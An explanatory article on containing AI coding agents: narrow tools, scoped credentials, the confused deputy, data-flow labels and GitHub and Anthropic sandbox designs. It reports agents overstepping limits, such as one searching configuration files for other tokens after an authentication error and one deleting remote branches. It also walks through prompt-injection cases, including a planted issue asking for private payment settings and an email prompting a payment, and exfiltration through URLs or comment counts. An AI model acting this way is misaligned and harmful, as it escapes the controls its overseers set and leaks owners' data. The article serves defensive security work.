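# Narrow tools for AI agents: draft-only changes, destination checks and approval of irreversible actions

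## What an agent's tools allow it to do

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step itself. Software teams use agents to fix bugs, write tests and update documentation, so the agents need to be able to read and change code. The easiest tool to give them is a general-purpose shell, which runs any command the agent writes, with all the access of the account it runs under. The alternative is a set of narrow tools, each of which can produce only one kind of effect, within limits set by someone other than the agent. For example, a narrow tool might let an agent propose changes to one codebase but not deploy them.

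The idea of giving agents narrow tools leads to three controls: tools that can propose a code change but cannot make it final, checks on where an agent may write or send data, and a separate approval step for irreversible actions. All three depend on how a tool call works.

### From the model to the service

A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes the usual loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema (a description of the arguments the tool accepts). The model answers with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool name and arguments. Ordinary software reads the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model, which makes another call or gives its final answer. The model receives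 the tool's schema and result but never its code.

When the operation concerns an outside service, an adapter checks the tool call, adds the credential (a token or key that proves to the service that the holder may act) and carries out the call. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a program called a server does this job. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls. A model may also carry an identifier from one call to the next, such as the number of a shopping basket. Where users log in, the specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check on every call whether the caller may use it. Likewise, an agent working on code can write the name of any repository into an argument, so the name alone should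 not give it access.

An agent's credential determines what it can do on a service. A code-hosting service such as GitHub receives the agent's request and token, but not its prompt. If the prompt tells the agent to change only one repository and the token covers forty, GitHub will accept changes to all forty. A well-worded prompt is still useful because it makes an unwanted request less likely, but it doesn't affect what happens once the agent has made the request.

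According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a personal access token can do whatever its owner can do, except what its scopes or permissions exclude. The older "classic" type can reach every repository in every organisation the owner has access to, as well as the owner's personal repositories. The newer fine-grained type works for a single user or organisation, and its owner can limit it to chosen repositories and permissions. GitHub recommends the newer type but says it cannot yet do some things, such as reach several organisations at once or contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member. So some people will keep a broad token for these tasks and then give it to an agent.

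An adapter can limit an agent more tightly than the credential does by refusing some of the calls that the credential would allow. This only works while the agent has no other route to the credential. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains the security design of a system for running agents inside GitHub's automation service, notes that an agent with shell access can find credentials by reading configuration files, SSH keys, process information and logs, then upload them or hide them in a public comment. The credential's location therefore matters as much as its permissions. Security engineers call the general remedy least privilege, and one of the failures it guards against is known as the confused deputy.

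A tool with a simple name can still allow a wide range of actions. One of the Model Context Protocol's own examples is a tool called "execute_sql", which takes a region and a database query as arguments. The schema accepts any query as text, whether it reads one row or deletes a table. Unless the server adds its own check, the tool can run any query that its database account permits. The specification also warns applications not to trust a description of a tool's behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server.

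### Git in brief

Most of the relevant designs and incidents involve git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A repository holds a project's files and their complete history. A commit is one saved change, with an identifier and a record of who made it and when. A branch is a parallel version of the project where a developer can work without changing the main branch, which others build on or deploy from.

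A remote is a copy of the repository on a server, and pushing means uploading commits to it. According to the Git manual, a push can go to any URL, not just the project's usual server. An agent that can run git with open network access can therefore send a whole codebase to a stranger with one routine command.

Git normally rejects a push that would overwrite commits it does not build on. A force-push skips that check, so if a colleague has added work in the meantime, force-pushing without checking for it first loses that work. Git's documentation warns about this.

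A pull request is a proposal to bring the changes on one branch into another, and people can read and discuss them first. Merging makes the changes part of the target branch. A draft pull request is marked as not ready, and GitHub won't merge it in that state. After a bad merge, a developer can make a revert, which the Dr. Eberle Zentrum glossary of git terms describes as a new commit that undoes an earlier one while preserving the history.

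When someone commits a proposed change, a server usually builds the software and runs the tests, a practice called continuous integration. An administrator can also protect a branch so that nobody can merge into it until these checks pass or a reviewer approves. By default, each protection rule also blocks force-pushes to the branch and prevents its deletion, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

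On GitHub, a token that lets an agent upload its own work also lets it merge that work, unless branch protection or an adapter prevents it. Opening a pull request through GitHub's API requires write permission on "Pull requests", while merging requires write permission on "Contents", which is also needed to push a branch. GitHub's ready-made link for creating a token to "update code and open a pull request" requests write access to contents, pull requests and the workflow files that define the automated checks.

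### Four reasons for a harmful action

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post by the company about its coding agent, draws on that log and distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An over-eager agent understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would allow. In one case, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use.

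An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It might mistake a shared resource for a test resource, or somebody else's branch for its own. This seems to have happened when a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file, web page or tool output, to make the agent do the attacker's task instead of the user's.

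The last reason is that a model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. Because this is one company's account of its own models at one date, a design meant to last should not depend on it.

The categories overlap. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. The post classifies this as over-eagerness, but "honest mistake" would describe it about as well. An investigator would find the same delete command whether the cause was over-eagerness, an honest mistake or a hidden instruction.

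This is why a limit on effects works the same way for all four. The adapter allows or blocks a call based on the tool name and arguments. It doesn't need to establish why the agent made the call, and usually couldn't. Measures aimed at the model itself work better in some cases than in others. Clearer instructions, for instance, help against mistakes but do little against a model with its own goals. Anthropic also concludes that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action", although it does so with a classifier, a second model that judges each action as it comes. A narrow tool is cruder. If no tool can delete a branch, nobody has to judge whether a particular deletion is acceptable.

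The cause still affects what the agent does after a refusal. An agent that made a mistake may well report the error and stop. One that is over-eager or following an attacker's instructions may look for a way around the limit, as the agent that searched for tokens did. A limit has to withstand repeated attempts, because one that stops only the first mainly protects against accidents.

### A failing test in acme/shop

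Take a made-up company, Acme, with forty repositories on GitHub. A test in one of them, acme/shop, has started to fail. Somebody has opened an issue about it (an entry in the repository's public or internal list of problems), and a developer asks an agent to fix it. She gives the agent a shell on her own machine and her classic token, which can write to all forty repositories. The agent could then:

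- correct the code and push it to a new branch, which is what she wants;
- push directly to the main branch, or open a pull request and merge it, if nobody has protected main;
- force-push over a colleague's commits, or delete branches that look abandoned;
- get rid of the failure by deleting the test, or by editing the workflow file that runs it if the token extends that far;
- do any of this in the other thirty-nine repositories;
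- push the source code to an outside URL, or put it in a gist, a shareable file that anyone with the link can open;
- search the machine for other credentials and use them on systems unconnected with GitHub.

None of this requires a software flaw. Every item is an ordinary use of a shell and a valid token.

Suppose the developer replaces both with three narrow tools. The first reads files in acme/shop. The second proposes a patch. The agent supplies the changed lines and a description, and the adapter puts them on a new branch and opens a draft pull request. The third posts a comment on the issue that started the task. The adapter runs on a different machine and holds a fine-grained token for acme/shop alone. The repository and issue number are fixed settings in the adapter, so the agent cannot supply others. No tool merges, deletes, force-pushes or sends anything to an address the agent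 chooses.

Narrow tools rule out most of the list, whichever of the four reasons applies. If the issue contains a planted instruction to copy Acme's payment code into a comment, the agent may try to obey, but it cannot read the repository that holds the code. It can post what it does read only where people with access to acme/shop will see it, and most of them could already read the same files. This protection would be lost if the reading tool covered private repositories and the issue were public.

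The agent can still do some harm. Its patch can be wrong or can delete the test, and the checks may still pass, so that only an attentive reviewer will notice. The agent can also flood the project with pointless drafts and comments. GitHub notes that a hijacked agent can send this sort of spam without holding any secrets, and its system lets a workflow's author cap the number of pull requests per run. Continuous integration may also run the proposed code before anyone has read it, so a malicious patch can access any credential available to the checks.

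With only the three tools, however, the agent cannot run the failing test, so it must guess at a fix and wait for the checks. GitHub acknowledges this trade-off, because coding work needs compilers, interpreters and scripts. One compromise is to give the agent a shell inside a closed container, with no GitHub credential and tightly limited network access, and let it submit the finished patch through the narrow tool. The agent can then run tests in the shell, which is of little use for anything on the list above.

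Nothing so far requires an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or a separate checking system permits it. The need arises when the developer also asks the agent to, say, delete the old branches or deploy the fix to customers. Some such actions are irreversible, meaning that whoever took them lacks the authority or saved state to restore what was there before. A merge is often reversible, since a revert undoes it, unless the merge has already triggered a deployment. Publishing a secret is never reversible. Whether a deleted branch can be restored depends on whether someone kept a copy. For irreversible actions, Acme could add a tool that only files a request, and leave the decision to someone else.

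| Control | Failure it is meant to prevent | A failure it does not address |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-only changes | The agent's code reaches the main branch before anyone has reviewed it | A reviewer approves a harmful patch |
| Repository and destination checks | The agent changes other repositories or sends data to an outside address | The agent posts harmful or confidential text to a permitted destination |
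| Approval of irreversible actions | The agent deletes, overwrites or publishes something for good on its own decision | The approver says yes without understanding the request |

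## The security theory behind narrow tools

The case for narrow tools dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists worked out how to limit programs that might go wrong or be tricked. Most of their findings apply to tool calls with little change.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. Lecturers still teach the list, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces the original page for a university security course. Of the eight, least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults apply most directly to tool calls.

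Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. For an agent, the job is the current task. A developer who wants one test fixed in acme/shop should give the agent access only to that repository, even if tomorrow's task will be in another.

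Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. An agent's adapter therefore has to check each call, including the values in it, even if the session began with a decision about which tools the agent may use. The agent must also be unable to bypass the adapter.

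Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains. If the rules block access instead, a faulty one tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. An adapter should therefore list the repositories an agent may change, rather than the ones it may not, and refuse the change if its own check produces an error.

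Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes a bug of this sort in ScopeGate, his program for checking agents' tool calls. An early version used a simple comparison to keep payments under a ceiling, but the value "not a number", which software uses for undefined results, got past it. The repaired version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

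Two of the other principles also apply. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, which favours an adapter that one person can read in full. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, which different people or programs can hold. An approval gate uses this principle so that deceiving one key-holder is not enough.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The same seems to be true of software for building agents. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limited which tools an agent could call, but none checked a call's argument values against a policy before carrying it out. In a demonstration with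 a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code carried out a well-formed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, without checking whose account it was. These toolkits leave that check to the developers who use them, so Mellafe Zuvic does not report its absence as a vulnerability.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used, in a SYSX file called STAT. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

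SYSX also contained the file BILL, which held the company's billing information. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite BILL, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and the compiler would need an update for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the licence. The engineers did let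 programs choose between their own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler acting on behalf of two parties. It was supposed to use its own licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to keep the two separate.

An agent can end up in the same position. Suppose acme/shop is public, acme/payments is private, and the agent holds the developer's token for all forty repositories. A stranger opens an issue about the failing test and adds that whoever fixes it should copy the payment settings into a comment so others can reproduce the fault.

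| Step | The compiler at Tymshare | The agent at Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives the program broad authority for a good reason | A licence to write in SYSX, for the statistics | A token for forty repositories, for coding work |
| Someone without that authority supplies text | A user types a file name | A stranger writes an issue |
| The text names a target | BILL | acme/payments |
| The program passes the name on | To the operating system | To GitHub, in a tool call |
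| The service checks the program's authority | The compiler has a licence, so the write succeeds | The token is valid, so the read succeeds |
| Harm follows | Debugging output replaces the billing information | The agent posts private settings in a public comment |

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions. Let U be a user, D the deputy, and (o, r) a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when U lacks (o, r), D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a result. At Tymshare, o was BILL and r was the right to write. At Acme, o is acme/payments, r is the right to read, and the issue is the request.

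*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the logged-in user who started the task is the one who lacks the right. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent can read the personnel database but the employee cannot. The paper's remedy is to run the agent with the employee's permissions. This would not help at Acme, because the developer who started the task is allowed to read both repositories.

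An agent is also harder to predict than a compiler, because whether it obeys a request depends on the wording and partly on chance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, adds that the harmful request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output instead of as an explicit command. Acme can't solve this by keeping the agent from reading the issue, because the issue describes the work.

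### Capabilities

Hardy proposed that programs request access with capabilities instead of names. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" which proves that whoever presents it may use the object named in it. Under Hardy's scheme, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would give it a capability for the output file. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for that file to give, and typing the name would do nothing. The compiler would need no rules about directories, because each capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it.

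Unix-like operating systems have something close to this. When a program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. A set of lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, shows how file descriptors can solve Hardy's problem. A launcher program with limited access opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher is not allowed to open BILL, the compiler never gets a descriptor for it.

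*Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a summary of a 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues, calls the underlying property "no designation without authority", meaning that a program cannot refer to something it has no right to use. The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version but never a stronger one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents that delegate work. An agent that may read and comment could give a helper agent only the right to read.

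A language model cannot hold a capability in the strict sense, because it only produces text. The adapter has to hold the capability for it, as Acme's does with its fixed repository and issue number. If a task needed several repositories, the adapter could give the agent a short label for each and accept only those labels. The stranger can still mention acme/payments, but the name no longer gives the agent access to that repository.

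Surapani and colleagues claim that "the confused deputy cannot arise" if components can use only the references they hold, which seems too strong for agents. If a task requires reading acme/payments and commenting in public, the agent legitimately holds both capabilities, and the stranger can still persuade it to use them together. They also note that a capability as broad as "email API" permits too much, and that no agent framework in their review applies the approach from end to end.

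### Authority as reachable effects

Security researchers distinguish permission from authority. In a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) gave the example of a service that updates a database when called. The caller has permission to call the service, and therefore the authority to update the database through it. Likewise, an agent's permissions are the tool calls it may make, and its authority is everything those calls can cause.

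This can be put more exactly. For each tool t, let P(t) be the set of arguments that the adapter permits, and let E(t, x) be the set of effects that can follow from calling t with argument x. Then:

authority = the union of E(t, x) over every tool t and every x in P(t)

An agent's authority includes the effects it can cause through other software, such as a deployment that starts after a push. An agent with twenty tools can have less authority than an agent with one tool that accepts a wide enough range of arguments.

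Some developers give an agent a shell with an allowlist of commands, so that harmless ones such as "ls", which lists files, run without approval. If they add "python" or "node", which run Python and JavaScript programs, the agent can pass either command a whole program that deletes files, searches for tokens or uploads a folder. The program can also start other commands, including a force-push that the allowlist would have refused. P(python) contains every possible Python program, so permitting "python" is nearly the same as permitting everything. Only limits outside the allowlist still apply. For instance, a Python program can't reach the network if the agent's container has no network access. A command such as "make", which carries out instructions stored in a file, has the same problem if the agent can edit the file.

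A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, because each request gives the page's address to a server whose owner can record it. If the tool accepts any address, the agent can send out anything it knows, for example by adding the contents of a private file to the end of an address on an attacker's server. The agent may also be able to reach services inside the company's network that are closed to outsiders. A narrow version would let the agent choose from a few fixed pages, or would at least refuse any host that is not on an approved list.

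### Five levels of privilege

There are several places to reduce an agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels:

- The tool inventory is the set of tools the agent can see. Acme's agent has no merge tool.
- At the level of invocation, the system asks whether the current step needs the tool. Acme could withhold the comment tool until the agent has opened a draft pull request.
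- Argument limits restrict the object, recipient, path or amount in a call. Acme's adapter accepts only one repository.
- Data limits control how much of a result goes back to the model. The adapter could remove passwords from a file before the agent sees it.
- Delegation limits prevent a helper agent from receiving more authority than its part of the task requires.

Listing the tools an agent can call is not enough to make it safe, because the danger of an interpreter such as "python" depends entirely on the code passed to it as an argument. Limiting the data that tools return also helps, because an agent cannot leak data it never received.

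Surapani and colleagues illustrate a failure of delegation with an agent asked to summarise the invoices in a user's inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance helper but does not pass on the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

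The field has no agreed way to measure how well such limits work. Surapani and colleagues suggest counting wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Inconvenience to users also matters for security, because a developer who finds the narrow tools unbearable will go back to the shell.

### Who writes the policy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles assume that somebody knows what the job requires. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents to phone apps to explain why this is hard to know for an agent. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance and others can examine the code to see whether it needs them. An agent's permissions are harder to choose in advance because its task is whatever the user types.

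Their example is an agent that has to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, another code-hosting service, to say that the work is done. On GitLab, it should only be able to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Clearing its context (the text the model is working from) before setting them would be safe but would lose the earlier work. Keeping the context means choosing the new permissions while it still contains text from strangers.

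Mellafe Zuvic wants the operator to write the policy without using model output at any stage. Otherwise, an instruction that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule for judging it. This approach is safer but suits only tasks that the operator foresaw. A model could instead work out the permissions from each request, but it would sometimes get them wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit a check that works 99% of the time.

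Acme avoids most of this difficulty because its tasks start from an issue. Ordinary software can take the repository and issue number from the event that started the task and fix them in the adapter before the agent reads anything. A request such as "tidy up our old projects" contains much less information that the software could use in this way.

### Permitted actions that combine

A sensible policy can still permit every step of something it should prevent. Suppose action *a* copies a secret from a private place into an agent's context, and action *b* publishes text from that context. The agent needs *a* to do its work and *b* to report on it, so the policy permits both. The agent can then publish the secret by taking *a* followed by *b*.

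- If the agent takes only *a*, no outsider learns the secret.
- If it takes only *b*, or *b* before *a*, it publishes something harmless.
- If it takes *a* and then *b*, it may publish the secret.

A checker that receives only the name of the requested action cannot distinguish the harmless *b* from the harmful one. It must either always refuse *b*, which blocks the useful reports, or allow it and risk the leak. Checking the text before publication would catch a direct copy of the secret, but the agent could translate it, encode it or split it across several messages. Real agents have leaked private code to the public in this way.

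*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a related limit. A monitor that ignores both the content and the quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent a leak to a destination that the policy permits and outsiders can observe. Quantity matters because an agent could post one comment to mean "yes" and two to mean "no". The paper concludes that capabilities need support from content monitoring and declassification, a deliberate decision to release particular private data.

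Harmless permissions can combine in other ways. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of these reveals alone. In a single-author preprint, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) considers combinations across agents, such as an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. It would be hard to find all such combinations in advance. Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed that it is generally difficult to decide whether someone could eventually acquire a given right, unless the system restricts how rights can change.

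Tracking where data came from gives the checker the history it lacks. When *a* brings in the secret, the system labels it private and gives the same label to anything derived from it. *b* may publish only public data, so the agent can take *b* on its own, but not after *a* if the text draws on the secret. Denning generalised this idea in the 1970s with a lattice of security classes, an ordering that determines where each kind of data may flow.

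Labels can also mark data as untrusted. The system could label the stranger's issue this way and refuse to let it determine which repository the agent reads. The confused deputy is partly a problem of untrusted data influencing trusted results. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally studies how preventing confused deputy attacks relates to preventing that influence.

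Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to an ordinary program, where an analyst can follow each value from line to line. Once a model has read a private file and a public issue together, nobody can be sure which of them influenced a given sentence. Labeling everything the model writes afterwards as private is cautious, but it prevents the agent from announcing even that the test now passes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a program for the task, so that standard methods can follow the data through it. This approach requires tools whose effects are clear from the call, which is another reason to prefer narrow tools to a shell.

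The evidence for these methods is still preliminary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that the unreviewed ones were concentrated in areas including runtime enforcement and information flow. They advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about those areas. Even if the tracking works perfectly, someone still has to decide when to remove a label, for instance when a developer wants to describe a private bug fix in public.

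## Published designs: tools that propose a change but cannot merge it

Acme and its three narrow tools are made up, but GitHub and Anthropic offer real systems with a similar design. An agent edits code in a closed environment, other software uploads the result to a branch on GitHub, and a person decides whether to merge it. The systems differ in what stops the agent from merging the code itself. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent relies on permissions that GitHub enforces. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a separate job to write to GitHub after the agent has finished. Claude Code on the web uses a proxy, a program that filters the agent's requests to GitHub.

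### Copilot cloud agent

GitHub runs Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, on its own infrastructure. The developer at Acme could assign it the issue about the failing test. GitHub first checks that she has write access to acme/shop, which is required to start the agent there. It then creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/" and gives the agent a temporary environment with restricted internet access, where it can edit the code and run the tests. The agent pushes its commits to the new branch and opens a draft pull request.

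The agent can push only to that one branch. GitHub doesn't let it run "git push" or other git commands directly, and its credential covers only simple pushes. It cannot mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. Drafts can't be merged on GitHub, so a person has to mark the pull request as ready and then merge it before the code can reach main. Any branch protection Acme has set up also applies to the agent.

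GitHub enforces these limits itself, so they hold even if a planted instruction leads the agent to attempt a merge. GitHub also tries to keep such instructions from reaching the agent. It withholds comments by people without write access and filters out hidden text, such as HTML comments. The filter wouldn't stop the stranger's request for Acme's payment settings, because the request was visible in the issue that the developer assigned to the agent.

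When a developer asked GitHub's Copilot agent to change an existing pull request, the agent used to be limited to opening a second one on top of the first, which she could read separately and decline. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* announced on 24 March 2026 that the agent now pushes straight to the existing branch, although she can still ask for a separate pull request.

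A person still has to merge the change. However, an existing pull request may no longer be a draft, and a reviewer may have approved it before the agent added its commits. Acme can turn on a GitHub branch protection option that cancels earlier approvals when new commits arrive.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

Agentic Workflows runs an agent inside GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. Actions divides work into jobs, each with its own permissions. The author of a workflow describes the task in plain language and lists the kinds of change that the agent may request. For the failing test in acme/shop, the process would go like this:

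1. GitHub starts a job that contains the agent and has only read permission. The agent edits files and makes commits in its own copy of the repository. It can even run "git merge" there, which affects only that copy.
2. To propose its fix, the agent calls a tool named "create_pull_request". The server behind the tool has no access to GitHub's API. It checks the form of the request and writes it to a file.
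3. The agent exits, and the job saves the file along with a patch containing the agent's commits.
4. Automatic checks examine what the agent produced, and can stop the process here.
5. A writing job starts, with permission to change the repository's contents and its pull requests. It fetches the latest version of the main branch, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes that branch and opens a draft pull request.

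If a colleague has changed the same lines since the agent started work, the writing job bases the branch on the agent's starting commit, and GitHub shows the conflict for a person to resolve.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, gives the central requirement in formal terms. Let C(t) be the set of credentials that the agent's environment can access at time t, and let W be the set of credentials that the writing job uses. Then, for every t from the agent's start to its end:

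C(t) ∩ W = ∅

The agent therefore never has a write credential to steal or misuse. The draft also requires the agent's requests to reach the writing job as a stored file, never through a network connection or a shared folder. The agent exits before the writing job processes them. It may get an error if a request is malformed, but it can't see the later checks reject a request and then try a variation. This would hinder an agent like the one in Anthropic's log that looked for other tokens after an error.

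The writing job's token could also merge pull requests, since pushing and merging need the same permission. The job doesn't merge them because its code has no merge step. None of the nine operations listed in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* merges a pull request.

An author can loosen the design in several ways. By default, the writing job adds random characters to the branch name the agent chose, so the patch cannot change an existing branch. If the author turns this off and also lets the job delete and recreate a branch with the same name, the agent could overwrite a colleague's work. Another operation submits reviews, which can include approvals, though GitHub recommends allowing only comments. The author can also give the agent write permission directly, but GitHub recommends using the separate job.

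### Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web gives the agent a fresh virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, with a copy of the repository, where it can run any command. When the agent reaches a stopping point, it pushes a branch to GitHub. The developer then reviews the changes and creates the pull request from Anthropic's web page.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the system, describes how the push goes through a proxy outside the virtual machine. The git program inside the machine logs in to the proxy with a credential of limited scope. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the request, for instance that the push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the push. An attacker who copied every file in the virtual machine would not obtain the developer's token.

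In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described a proxy that limited pushes to the session's current branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy no longer limits which branches a push can update, though it blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. Anthropic tells users to set that limit on GitHub, through branch protection or rulesets (a newer way to write similar rules).

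The barrier between the agent and Acme's main branch is now a setting in acme/shop that somebody has to turn on. Without it, the agent can push its patch directly to main, which has the same result as merging it. The agent can also send requests to GitHub's API, and the proxy attaches the developer's real credentials to these too. Anthropic doesn't list merging a pull request among the blocked operations, so Acme should assume that the agent can merge whatever the developer can.

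A sensible rule for main would require a pull request, at least one approval and passing checks. But by default, GitHub doesn't apply protection rules to a repository's administrators. If the developer is an administrator of acme/shop, an agent using her credentials may be able to push directly to main even though her colleagues can't. Acme can apply the rule to administrators too, or connect the agent through an account without administrator rights.

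Other proxies are much stricter. In an NVIDIA tutorial, a user gives Claude Code a GitHub token and asks it to push a small script. The proxy blocks the push before it reaches GitHub, whatever the token permits, because the sandbox's default policy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it.

### Who holds the credentials

The table follows the patch for acme/shop from the first edit to the merge and shows whose credential each step uses.

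| Step | Copilot cloud agent | Agentic Workflows | Claude Code on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and test the code | The agent's credential, which can write to one branch | At most a read-only token | A limited credential for the proxy |
| Upload the branch | The agent's credential | The writing job's token | The developer's token, attached by the proxy |
| Open the pull request | The agent's credential | The writing job's token | The developer's login |
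| Run the checks | The checks' own secrets, once a person agrees | No checks run by default | The checks' own secrets |
| Approve the change | A reviewer who didn't request it | A reviewer | A reviewer other than the developer |
| Merge | A person with write access | A person with write access | A person with write access, or the agent if GitHub's rules allow it |

An attacker who gains full control of Copilot cloud agent's sandbox can put any code on one branch and describe it misleadingly in the pull request. With Agentic Workflows, an attacker with the same control can't change anything on GitHub while the agent is running, but can fill the output file with any requests that the workflow's author has allowed. GitHub accepts in its specification the remaining risk that such requests will look legitimate but be inappropriate.

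Claude Code on the web lets the attacker do more. Until the session ends, the attacker can update any unprotected branch in the attached repositories and send API requests as the developer. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, because the proxy protects the developer's token from theft but does less to prevent the attacker from using the token through the proxy.

A flaw in the sandbox could make things worse. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the components Agentic Workflows depends on for its security, including the firewall, the software that runs the containers and the operating system's kernel. But even an agent that broke out of its container should not find the write token, because the job that holds the token hasn't started yet. This makes Agentic Workflows the strongest of the three designs for a team whose main worry is unauthorised changes. Its drawback is that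 the agent cannot see what happens to its pull request and correct it in the same run.

### A shell with few ways out

All three designs let the agent run its own programs in a sandbox that limits what those programs can affect. In the earlier formula for authority, P(shell), the set of commands the agent may run, is as large as for any general-purpose shell. But E(shell, x), the effects a command can have, consists almost entirely of changes to temporary files and programs. If the agent deletes its whole copy of acme/shop, the developer loses one run. To change anything outside the sandbox, the agent has to use one of a few exits, such as "create_pull_request", and those can be narrow tools.

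This works only if the sandbox restricts both files and network connections. As Anthropic points out, an agent with open network access could send out any private keys it finds. An agent that can change files outside its own area could use them to escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

Compilers and test programs complicate the arrangement because they are usually installed on the same machine as passwords and keys. Agentic Workflows gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files but covers selected folders with empty ones. According to GitHub, this lets the agent use the installed programs without copying everything into its container.

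The agent needs another key to reach its language model. A separate container holds this key and forwards the agent's requests. GitHub cautions that the forwarding program doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container. A malicious program there could therefore run up charges with the model's provider, even though it couldn't copy the key.

Users can accidentally undo these protections. In Claude Code on the web, any command the agent runs can read the environment variables a user has set, so a developer who stores a GitHub token there gives the agent access to it.

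### Checks that run the agent's code

Limiting the agent to proposing changes doesn't protect Acme if continuous integration runs the agent's code with more access than the agent has. Acme's checks might have a password for a test database or a key to its cloud account. A hijacked agent could write a "test" that reads the key and sends it to an attacker. Limits on the agent's network access would not stop this, because the test runs outside the agent's sandbox.

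Open-source projects already face a version of this problem. GitHub calls it a "pwn request" when a privileged workflow fetches and runs code from a fork, a stranger's copy of the repository. An agent that has read a stranger's instructions can produce equally dangerous code from inside the project.

GitHub therefore treats Copilot cloud agent like an outside contributor. Workflows don't run on its changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises that person to inspect the changes first, especially any in the folder that holds the workflow definitions.

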